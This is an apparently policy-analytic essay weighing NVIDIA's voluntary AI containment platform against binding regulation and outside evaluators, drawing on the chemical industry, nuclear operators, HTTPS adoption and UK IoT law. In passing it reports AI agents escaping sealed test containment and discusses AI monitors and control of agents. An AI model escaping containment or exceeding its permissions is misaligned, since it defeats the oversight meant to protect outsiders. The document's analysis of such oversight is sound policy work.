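Engineers can move faster than legislators. NVIDIA announced a platform within three months of the Hugging Face breach. The federal government's main response, a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, had 120 days just to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In late October Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and outside evaluation. Software maintainers can also correct a mistake in days, while a legislature may take years to amend a bad definition.

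Engineers can also be far more specific than legislators. A company that uses OpenShell can decide which program may read which part of which website. Writing that list into a statute would be impractical because it would quickly go out of date. A legislature can require "adequate containment" and leave the details to engineers, but someone still has to work out what counts as adequate, and a good platform is one answer.

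Software crosses borders more easily than regulation does. The same runtime works in Texas, Germany and Singapore, while a state's inspectors have no authority in another country. This is an advantage when an agent in one country can break into a computer in another.

The last reason is the cost to small firms. Rules often carry fixed costs, such as lawyers, paperwork and testing fees, which are harder for a company of five people to bear than for one of fifty thousand. The official phone test that most Shenzhen assemblers avoided was one such cost. A free runtime gives a small firm protection that it could never have developed itself. This is probably the strongest part of Huang's argument, because many small firms would have no containment without a shared tool, whatever the law said.

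These reasons all support publishing a platform, but they support doing without a law only if the companies that matter will use the platform without being required to.

### The case for binding rules and outside evaluators

Several of the developers that a law would bind have asked for one. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and pledged to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

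A company may ask a government to require something it could do voluntarily because, as the employees' letter says, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose two labs would each like to spend an extra two months on testing. If only one does, the other releases first and takes the customers. Both may then skip the testing, although each would have preferred that both do it. A law solves this problem by requiring both to test. The labs could also make an agreement, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver that would let labs work together on safety.

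Huang rejects the premise that companies are being forced to launch anything. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein. He added that companies asking for regulation shouldn't ask for relief from the laws that already apply to them.

He has a point about agency. OpenAI, for example, has since voluntarily paused the training of its most capable models. But it did so after its agents had escaped several times. A company that can stop after an incident may still lack the incentive to prevent one, particularly if the victims are strangers.

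Huang's argument about relief from existing law is stronger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that some AI firms asked for liability shields, though he didn't name them. A shield would weaken liability, the one existing incentive for companies to avoid harming outsiders, so a company that wants both a shield and a new safety law should have to explain why the public would be better protected.

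Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Mother Jones argued that Huang's remarks in effect presented NVIDIA's platform as an alternative to regulation, and that AI companies' conduct makes them hard to trust to regulate themselves. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) Klein also pressed Huang on why the public should trust the labs. Townhall, a conservative site, disagreed, arguing that companies with customers, reputations and billions of dollars to lose don't need Washington to tell them that unsafe products are bad for business.

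### What each side has to gain

NVIDIA is the dominant supplier of chips for training and running AI models. An industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce its sales, but a shift towards safety testing need not, since Huang expects the computing power used for evaluation to grow as much as tenfold. NVIDIA also sells the hardware that Sentry requires. Export controls, a form of binding rule, have cost it money before. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after resigning, and on 3 December a Senate committee questioned him about NVIDIA chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

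OpenAI and Anthropic could also benefit from regulation, because they can afford compliance departments that a new competitor can't. A coordinated slowdown would let them spend less on competing while keeping their lead. Plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit have called the labs' plans to slow down "self-serving". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

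Given the interests involved, the claims that probably need the closest checking are NVIDIA's claim that markets are enough and the labs' claim that safety requires them to coordinate. Those interests don't show that either claim is wrong, since NVIDIA and the labs would also make these arguments if the arguments were sound.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after NVIDIA launched its platform, the two sides both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Huang, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

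Each signatory promised four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for risks involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and keeps the models out of other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

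This structure is respectable and goes beyond NVIDIA's platform by bringing in outsiders. But the signatories can choose their own auditors. The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves standards to later meetings among the companies. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may attract antitrust suits, because competitors would be setting standards together.

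On 3 December, officials met the six companies, and the White House then announced a timetable for the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
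| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

A deadline is progress, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has missed it. It is unclear how much of an auditor's report the public will see, or what happens to a company whose auditor finds that its controls don't work. Crowell & Moring also point out that, under the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law only "over time". The Accord could therefore become the basis for a law or a reason to delay one.

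### A safeguard that protects strangers

Harm to outsiders is a problem for Huang's premise about markets, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 10 and prevents losses of 4 to the firm and 20 to outsiders. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents 24 in total losses, but the firm declines it because it would pay 10 to save only 4.

Now suppose someone publishes a free platform that cuts the cost of the safeguard to 3. The firm adopts the safeguard because it pays 3 and saves 4. The outsiders get their 20 without a law, an inspector or a lawsuit. This is the best case for shared platforms, and it is plausible.

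Then suppose the safeguard slows the product down. Agents wait for approvals, customers complain, and the total cost to the firm rises to 6, so the firm declines the safeguard again.

| | Cost to the firm | Saving to the firm | Firm's net gain | Net gain including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 10 | 4 | −6 | +14 |
| Free platform | 3 | 4 | +1 | +21 |
| Free platform that slows the product | 6 | 4 | −2 | +18 |

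The platform was free throughout, but the cost of using it changed. Its publisher can reduce that cost but can't eliminate it. The firm never considered the 20 that outsiders stand to lose when making its decision.

Huang would reply that liability law makes the firm bear the harm it does to outsiders. If courts made the firm pay for all of that harm, the safeguard would save it 24 instead of 4, and the firm would adopt it even at a cost of 10. This is a good reply in principle, but it depends on how much injured outsiders recover. If they recover a fraction *p* of their losses, the safeguard saves the firm 4 + 20*p*. The firm then adopts it only if *p* is above 0.3 without any platform, or above 0.1 with the free but slow platform. With the platform, a weaker liability system is enough to get the firm to adopt the safeguard, which is a reason to have both.

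Outsiders may not be able to recover even a tenth of their losses from a developer whose agents have got loose. They would have to find out whose agents caused the harm and, in many cases, prove that the developer was careless. A small victim might not think a lawsuit worth the money, and a developer that caused an enormous loss might not have the money to pay for it. Baker Botts reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force must consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. A month after Huang told governments to apply the laws they had, the American government was still working out how far those laws reached.

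### Counting risk instead of firms

A second invented example concerns the difference between how many firms adopt a platform and how much danger it removes. The protection that a platform gives is a sum over groups of firms:

protection = sum of (share of risk × adoption × correct set-up × effectiveness)

Suppose that ordinary firms, which use agents for office work and customer service, account for 30% of the risk, and the leading AI laboratories account for the other 70%. Suppose also that 90% of the firms and 40% of the laboratories adopt the platform. In both groups, 80% of adopters set it up correctly, and a correct set-up stops 90% of the harm.

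| | Share of risk | Adoption | Correct set-up | Effectiveness | Risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 19.4% |
| Leading laboratories | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20.2% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 39.6% |

The platform covers about 40% of the risk. Yet if there were a thousand ordinary firms and ten laboratories, its publisher could truthfully announce that nearly nine in ten of them had adopted it.

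Getting every remaining ordinary firm to adopt would raise the total only from about 40% to 42%, while getting the laboratories up to 90% would raise it to about 65%. A law for a handful of laboratories might therefore do more than a campaign aimed at everyone else, and it would not apply to small firms.

Nobody has measured the real shares of risk, and someone who thinks that most of the danger comes from ordinary firms with badly configured agents would calculate a much higher total coverage. The example also favors the platform by assuming that containment works as well on the laboratories' most capable models as on an office assistant. If effectiveness in the laboratories were 0.5, total coverage would drop to about 31%.

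A defender of voluntary adoption can reply that the laboratories have the most to lose from another escape and so will adopt without a law. Zuckerberg made a related prediction when he said that any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind. That could turn out to be right. But it is a forecast about a few companies, and in December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Google was among the ten that NVIDIA named as having adopted OpenShell. (They may well have good containment of their own.)

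### Free riding in the chemical industry

Companies in one industry share a reputation, so when one causes a disaster, the public also blames the rest. All of them therefore benefit if each behaves well. But each can also benefit from the others' good behavior without sharing the expense, which economists call free riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding among the main challenges to self-regulation, along with the risk that a voluntary scheme attracts firms that care more about the label than about doing the work.

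The best-studied test comes from the chemical industry. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and in 1989 the main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in response to the industry's terrible reputation. Members had to follow codes of conduct on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association didn't expel those that failed. Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have taken on this role only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe, a group that AI developers seem to be joining.

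The classic study is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which used federal records of toxic releases from about 1,500 companies to compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, allowing for plant size and the type of chemicals made. Members tended to be dirtier firms to begin with. Pollution fell across the industry, but more slowly among members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the general improvement came mainly from public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

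Firms chose whether to join, so members may have had older plants or harder problems and might have done even worse outside the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to address this. These are factors that affect whether a company joins but shouldn't otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. The study followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners joined released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners didn't. Perhaps membership protected a firm's reputation well enough for it to relax.

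*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. The programme thus seems to have worked for accidents but failed for toxic releases. A possible reason, suggested by the invented example, is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the damage from toxic releases falls on the neighbours.

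Some economists find voluntary environmental programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or worse (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By 2002, Responsible Care had adopted a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, later concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

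### Why nuclear operators did better

Defenders of self-regulation can point to a much more successful case, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear power companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry for all of them.

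Every company that operated a nuclear plant joined INPO, which sent teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives learned one another's grades at a private meeting, which was embarrassing for those with the lowest grades. Rees credits the institute with a large improvement in how the industry ran its plants.

But INPO had more than embarrassment to rely on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant, and the industry's insurer took INPO's judgments into account. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, and the owner did little. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the top managers left.

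AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster could bring restrictions on everyone, so an INPO for AI is worth considering. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside the labs would do some of what INPO does. But the electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies and could share their best methods without losing customers, while AI labs compete fiercely. The AI industry also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so anyone who wants to copy INPO's success would have to explain what would take the Commission's place when a lab ignores its evaluators.

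### When a voluntary scheme heads off a law

Economists are less sure than many critics that it is bad for an industry to adopt a safeguard to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which pre-empting a law can leave both the companies and the public better off.

The model depends on the cost of political action. People who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, and companies spend money opposing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6. The public would campaign and end up with 4. The companies foresee this and act first. If they voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 4, a law would add slightly less than 6, too little to justify the campaign. The public doesn't campaign, and ends up with slightly more than the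 4 it would have gained by campaigning. The companies avoid both the stricter law and the expense of resisting it.

Without the threat of a law, the companies would have offered nothing. Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic releases. Companies cut their releases more in places where more people belonged to conservation groups and so could more easily have organised a campaign.

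Pre-emption raises welfare in this model because people know what protection they are getting. If a voluntary measure appears to be worth 5 but is worth only 1, the public will call off a campaign that would have left it with 4. A long list of partners could easily create that false impression. Companies can also weaken their safeguards later, once the campaigners have disbanded and would find it expensive to start again. And companies can prevent a campaign more cheaply by making campaigning harder. If they can raise its cost from 6 to 11, they needn't offer any protection.

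So a supporter of the White House Accord can argue that it avoids a long fight over legislation and still gets most of the benefit. Much then depends on the auditors, who could tell the public whether the industry has offered it a 5 or a 1, if the companies let them publish what they find. It also depends on legislators keeping a new law a real possibility, because the industry has no reason to offer anything if an administration promises there will never be one.

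### NVIDIA as a private regulator

In October Huang suggested that NVIDIA could also discipline developers by withholding chips. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether it would cut off an irresponsible developer, he said, "It's a hypothetical, but yes," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He added that NVIDIA would talk to the company first, and that there are limits to how far it judges what customers do with its technology.

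If he meant it, NVIDIA would be a very powerful gatekeeper. Losing access to its chips would hurt most developers more than a $1 million fine. That power would also address the objection about free riding, since a lab couldn't ignore the platform and carry on as before.

NVIDIA would be a strange regulator, though, because it would be punishing its own best customers, at its own expense, for harm to people who don't buy its chips. It would have no published rules, and developers could not appeal its decisions except perhaps in court. Competitors might suspect it of calling developers unsafe because they bought from AMD. Developers with other sources of chips, such as Google, which designs its own, would have much less to fear.

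Companies that do adopt the platform may also worry about depending on one vendor, which can raise prices, drop a product or change its design to suit its other business. NVIDIA has done much to address this concern for OpenShell. The code is open source and a foundation now governs it, so others could continue the work if NVIDIA lost interest. The concern still applies to Sentry, which runs only on NVIDIA's hardware. A government that wanted to require a separate monitor of this kind would have to specify what the monitor must do, so that other chip makers could build one, or else give NVIDIA a monopoly by law.

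### Containing an agent and trusting it

Huang told Klein that the Hugging Face breach revealed two engineering problems. One was containment during tests. The other, in Dina's account of the interview, was alignment, by which Huang meant telling software clearly what it must not do while pursuing a goal. NVIDIA's platform mainly addresses containment.

A contained agent might still do the wrong thing if it could. This matters little in a sealed test but more in ordinary use, where an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. As companies give agents more work, they have to widen those permissions, and containment gives less protection.

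Huang proposes using AI to monitor AI. "AI is that monitor," he told Bloomberg, and he wants the industry to develop monitoring faster. A monitor that reads an agent's requests might catch a suspicious payment that a fixed rule would allow. But a company would have to test an AI monitor before trusting it, much as it would test the agent.

Containment is still worthwhile. It is most useful when you can't be sure an agent is trustworthy, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a capable agent. A legislature can't guarantee it either, but it can decide who has to be convinced before the agent gets wider permissions. Under Huang's approach, the developer and its customers have to be convinced. Under the approach that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want, someone with no financial stake in the decision would also have to be convinced.

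## How free tools and browser pressure encrypted the web

The encryption of the web is probably the best evidence that shared infrastructure can take the place of a law. In 2015, most of the pages people opened in their browsers crossed the internet unencrypted. By about 2020, nearly all of them were encrypted, and the only government order discussed in the main studies of the change applied to the United States government's own websites.

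### What HTTPS protects

Browsers and websites exchange pages using a protocol called HTTP, and HTTPS is the encrypted version. According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), HTTPS stops anyone on the network between the browser and the website from reading or altering the traffic, and it lets the browser confirm that it has reached the intended site. Without HTTPS, governments can monitor what people read, internet providers can insert advertisements, and attackers can add malicious code to a harmless page.

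HTTPS doesn't show that a site is honest. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, were using it by 2019. Even with HTTPS, an eavesdropper can usually see which site someone is visiting.

Most of the benefit of HTTPS goes to visitors, while the site's owner does the work and pays for it. An online shop has good reason to protect its customers' card numbers, but the owner of a small blog gains little by protecting readers from surveillance. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blames "adverse economic incentives", along with technical complexity, for the slow spread of encryption. This split between who pays and who benefits makes HTTPS a fairer comparison for AI containment than a phone's circuit board.

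### Why many sites lacked it

A site that uses HTTPS needs a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to its encryption key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, checks the applicant and signs the document. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) found that in 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one site. StartCom, a smaller authority, gave certificates away for non-commercial use but charged for cancelling them. That charge became a problem when Heartbleed, a serious security bug, forced many sites to cancel their certificates.

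The work also put people off. A site owner had to create a key, write a formal request, prove control of the site, wait (sometimes for days) and configure the server with obscure commands. Installation alone often took an administrator more than an hour. A 2013 survey found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and that about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

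Owners had to repeat all this every year or so, and they let about 20% of certificates expire before renewing them. Browsers warned visitors about an expired certificate but generally not about a site that had never had one. An owner who let a certificate expire could therefore lose more visitors than one who had never used encryption.

### What Let's Encrypt automated

In 2013 engineers from Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, set up a non-profit organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run a free certificate authority. It opened to the public in December 2015 as Let's Encrypt. Its certificates cost nothing, and software does the work that the owner used to do:

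1. A program on the website's server registers with Let's Encrypt and requests a certificate for a name such as example.com.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, and the program puts it in a file at an agreed address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the code is there, the applicant must control the site.
4. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, with no human involved on either side.
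5. The program installs it. Certbot, the most widely used program in 2019, edits the server's settings, tests them, and undoes the changes if a test fails.
6. Before the certificate expires, the program requests another. Let's Encrypt limits certificates to 90 days, partly to push owners into automating this step.

The project produced a technical standard for these exchanges, called ACME, and open-source code for both the authority and the website. But ISRG also had to run the service. That cost about $3 million in 2018, and corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding. Automated renewal seems to have worked. In early 2019, 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all popular sites with HTTPS.

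Let's Encrypt's certificates also worked in almost every existing browser from the start, because an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for them. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, another free method of proving a site's identity, which engineers published in 2012. Sites and browser makers each had no reason to support DANE until the other did. Seven years later, it had almost no users on the web.

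### How far encryption spread

Adoption figures for HTTPS vary greatly depending on what the researchers counted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the longest series, which comes from Google's Chrome browser. ISRG (2019) gives a similar worldwide figure.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) | Thompson and colleagues |
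| Page loads worldwide | 39% (2015) | Over 80% (2019) | ISRG |
| 100 popular sites outside Google, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| A million ranked sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| The same million, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |

The encrypted share of page loads is much higher than the encrypted share of sites because people spend most of their time on a few large sites, which encrypted early. In February 2017, most desktop browsing was already encrypted, although only a tenth of the million sites used HTTPS by default.

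Even the share of page loads that are encrypted is an unreliable measure, because it depends on how people browse. Suppose two people search on Google, which is encrypted, and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one in ten of their page loads is encrypted. The other returns to Google between results, so half are.

Nearly all page loads from public websites are now encrypted. In October 2025, the share in Chrome was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, and over 99% on Android and Mac. These figures don't show how many attacks encryption prevented, which nobody has measured directly.

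### What the data can attribute to each cause

Several changes affected websites worldwide within a few years, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Many of the people who measured the spread of encryption had also worked to bring it about, at Let's Encrypt, Google or Mozilla. Their figures are probably sound, since outsiders can repeat many of the measurements, but their explanations deserve more caution.

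Free certificates helped small sites. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined, and Aas and colleagues report that most sites using it were new to HTTPS. But they found that its certificates were used in only 3.7% of new secure connections among people testing Firefox in September 2019. Most of the rise in encrypted page loads therefore came from larger sites with certificates from other authorities. Many of those sites could have paid for encryption years earlier.

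Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 long-lived, popular sites from 2015 to January 2019, and their figures help to limit how much of the growth in encryption can be credited to Let's Encrypt. The number of sites without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of about 41,800. By the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those had been unencrypted before, other authorities would account for more than a quarter of the drop. The other authorities' share is probably larger, because the researchers say that 75% of the long-standing popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had HTTPS from a more expensive supplier.

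Hosting companies, which run websites for other people, set up encryption for many small sites. About 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their services. The largest of those that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for 34% of the domain names Let's Encrypt covered. Their customers got encryption without having to know what a certificate was. Few hosting companies could have done this if they had to pay for each certificate, so it makes little sense to separate the hosts' contribution to the growth from that of the free certificates.

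The effect of search ranking on encryption is unknown. In 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites in its results, calling this "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues say only that it should in theory encourage sites that care about their ranking to encrypt.

Browser warnings came too late to explain the early growth. Firefox and Chrome began warning people about entering passwords and card numbers on unencrypted pages in early 2017, when most desktop page loads were already encrypted. Google had announced its plan in September 2016, so some sites may have acted in advance. By 2019, according to Aas and colleagues, Chrome, Firefox and other browsers had begun flagging unencrypted sites in general. Encryption kept growing as the warnings spread, but so did the use of free certificates, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

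Browser makers also put less visible pressure on sites by allowing some new features, such as finding a visitor's location, only on encrypted pages. Felt and her colleagues think many of the top sites switched to encryption because they wanted to use such features and because of public demand. They credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for the growth in encryption among smaller sites. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is based on a test.

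The American government ordered federal websites to use HTTPS. The order may have set an example, but it covered far too few sites to explain much of the worldwide rise in HTTPS use. It also doesn't show how a legal duty on private websites would have worked.

None of these causes explains well why encryption varied so much between countries. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted in the United States, but only 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Site owners in all three countries could get the same free certificates, and their visitors could use the same browsers. Felt and her colleagues suggest that culture, old equipment or local law might be responsible.

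### The sites that free tools didn't reach

Chrome's figures for encrypted traffic largely stopped growing after about 2020, although certificates for public sites were still free and easy to get. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies behind most of the remaining unencrypted traffic and concluded that for many of them the switch wasn't especially hard and "simply has not received attention". This traffic still matters because an attacker may need only one unencrypted page load to take over a connection.

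Google responded with a stronger penalty. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 21 October 2026 Chrome was asking all users by default for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Chrome asks again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google's claim that no other browser had yet asked for this permission by default.

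Chrome could hardly have introduced these warnings in 2015, when more than half of all page loads could have triggered one. People would soon have learned to click through them, or changed browsers. In the early data from the 2026 rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. The free tools made the warnings practical by reducing the number of sites they would affect, and the warnings now target owners who haven't encrypted their sites despite the free tools. The tools and the warnings were therefore complementary, although both came from private organisations.

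### Whether the same conditions hold for AI agents

Anyone can check from outside whether a website uses HTTPS. Browsers check on every visit, and researchers have scanned the whole internet to count the sites that use it. Outsiders can't check an agent's container this way. A company that receives a strange request from an agent can't tell whether the agent runs inside OpenShell, or whether its operator has allowed it to do almost anything.

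NVIDIA or someone else could perhaps build a signature for contained agents to attach to their requests. The signature would show that the runtime was switched on, but not that its limits were sensible, just as a web certificate shows who controls a domain name but not whether they are honest. Websites would also need a way to recognise and refuse agents without a signature, including those that pretend to be people.

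Even on the web, browsers put less pressure on private sites to encrypt. Thompson and colleagues report that private addresses, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router, are by far the largest source of unencrypted traffic left in Chrome. Certificates for these addresses are still hard to get because many networks use the same private names and no authority can establish who owns one. Chrome's new warning leaves them out by default. Google argues that the risk is lower there because an attacker would already have to be on the local network, but an agent that a company runs on its own machines is already on that network.

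The cost condition holds only in part. OpenShell is free, like a Let's Encrypt certificate, and unlike with DANE, a company can install it without waiting for anyone else to change. But Let's Encrypt could automate nearly everything because a machine can check its main question, whether the applicant controls the site. A machine usually can't check what an agent should be permitted to do, and waiting for approvals slows an agent down, whereas encryption barely slows a modern website. The main exception is a sealed test, the setting OpenAI's agents escaped from. Containment is most like a free certificate there, because the company can simply block everything outside.

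The biggest difference is probably who could punish a company that doesn't bother. Nearly every public website depends on a few browsers, whose makers can penalize both sites and certificate authorities. Google, for instance, says in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome will stop trusting one type of authority key from 15 March 2027. Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites that still depend on such a key.

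Browser makers also have a commercial reason to use this power, because unencrypted sites endanger the people who use their browsers. NVIDIA would have to punish its customers to protect strangers. Code hosts have some power over the developers who publish through them, but a lab can test an agent without publishing anything. AI developers could require containment from businesses that run agents on their models, which might work quite well for ordinary firms but wouldn't cover the developers' own tests.

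## Britain's code for connected home devices and the law that replaced it

Makers of connected home devices, such as baby monitors, cameras and smart plugs, have never faced a gatekeeper as powerful as the browser makers. In October 2018 the British government asked these companies to follow a voluntary security code, and in April 2024 it made parts of the code compulsory. A yearly survey recorded how many companies met one of these requirements before and after it became law.

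### What the Code asked for

The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) contains thirteen guidelines, most of them for manufacturers of everyday objects that connect to the internet (the "internet of things", or IoT). The Code is closer to a technical standard than to a reference design, because it describes results and leaves the engineering to each company. The government put three guidelines first because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term.

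1. No default passwords. Many devices left the factory with the same username and password, such as "admin" and "admin", and their makers relied on buyers to change them.
2. A vulnerability disclosure policy. Each company should publish a contact point where security researchers and others can report flaws, and should act on the reports in good time, which usually means within 90 days.
3. Updated software. Companies should supply security updates and tell buyers how long the updates will continue.

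The other ten cover matters such as encrypting sensitive data and letting owners delete their personal information.

A case from 2017 and 2018 shows why the second guideline matters. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an impact assessment by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), describes how researchers found a flaw in a brand of children's smart watch that exposed the wearer's location. They couldn't reach the manufacturer to report it. They then found similar flaws in other models, with about a million users in all.

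Most of these devices come through international supply chains, so the government also took the Code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a technical specification based on the Code in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard was voluntary, like the Code, but it added guidance and gave testers a better basis for assessing products.

### Uptake under the voluntary code

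The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has commissioned a survey on the second guideline every year since 2018. Researchers at Copper Horse, a British security firm, identify makers of connected devices from the best-seller lists of online retailers around the world, then search each maker's website for a way to report a security flaw. They don't send questionnaires, and they publish their data, so anyone can check the results.

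The survey counts each maker equally, whatever its sales, so an obscure brand counts as much as Samsung. It measures only whether a maker has a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The foundation announced the first results in *New IoTSF research identifies poor security practice of producers of connected products* (IoT Security Foundation, 2018), two months after the government published the Code, so the 2018 figure is roughly a baseline. The series comes from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

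| Survey year | Makers with a public way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% (90 of 332) |
| 2023 | 24.0% (107 of 446) |
| 2024 | 35.6% (163 of 458) |
| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) |

The researchers added more than a hundred makers to the sample in 2023, and the added makers did worse, so that year's drop doesn't mean that companies withdrew their policies.

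The share of makers with a reporting channel nearly tripled in four years of voluntary guidance, but almost three in four still had none. That is a poor result, since a channel mostly requires a web page, an email address and someone to read the messages.

### Why ministers turned to a law

In its *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (2019), DCMS recalled that it had preferred self-regulation but had said it would consider a law if necessary. It now proposed one, less than seven months after the Code came out, because it still saw "significant shortcomings" in many products. A manufacturer could fairly complain that seven months was hardly enough time to redesign a product, let alone show what a voluntary code could do.

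The law took another five years, however, and the evidence DCMS collected in the meantime did not support the manufacturers' case. By the time of the impact assessment, only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the Code. Pledges are a weak measure, since a company can follow a code without saying so, and far more than three had a reporting policy by then. Better evidence came from the consumer group Which?, which assessed 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021. About 10% had default passwords, and only four products came with clear information on how long security updates would last.

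DCMS blamed three market failures, one of which was external harm. In October 2016 attackers used malware called Mirai, which broke into home cameras and routers by trying common default passwords. The hijacked devices sent so much traffic to Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, that Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went offline. Researchers at the University of California estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners about $115,000 in electricity and bandwidth. Estimates of the number of devices range from 100,000 to 600,000, so the average owner lost between about 20 cents and $1.15. Few would have noticed a loss that small, and hardly anyone would pay extra for a camera to avoid it.

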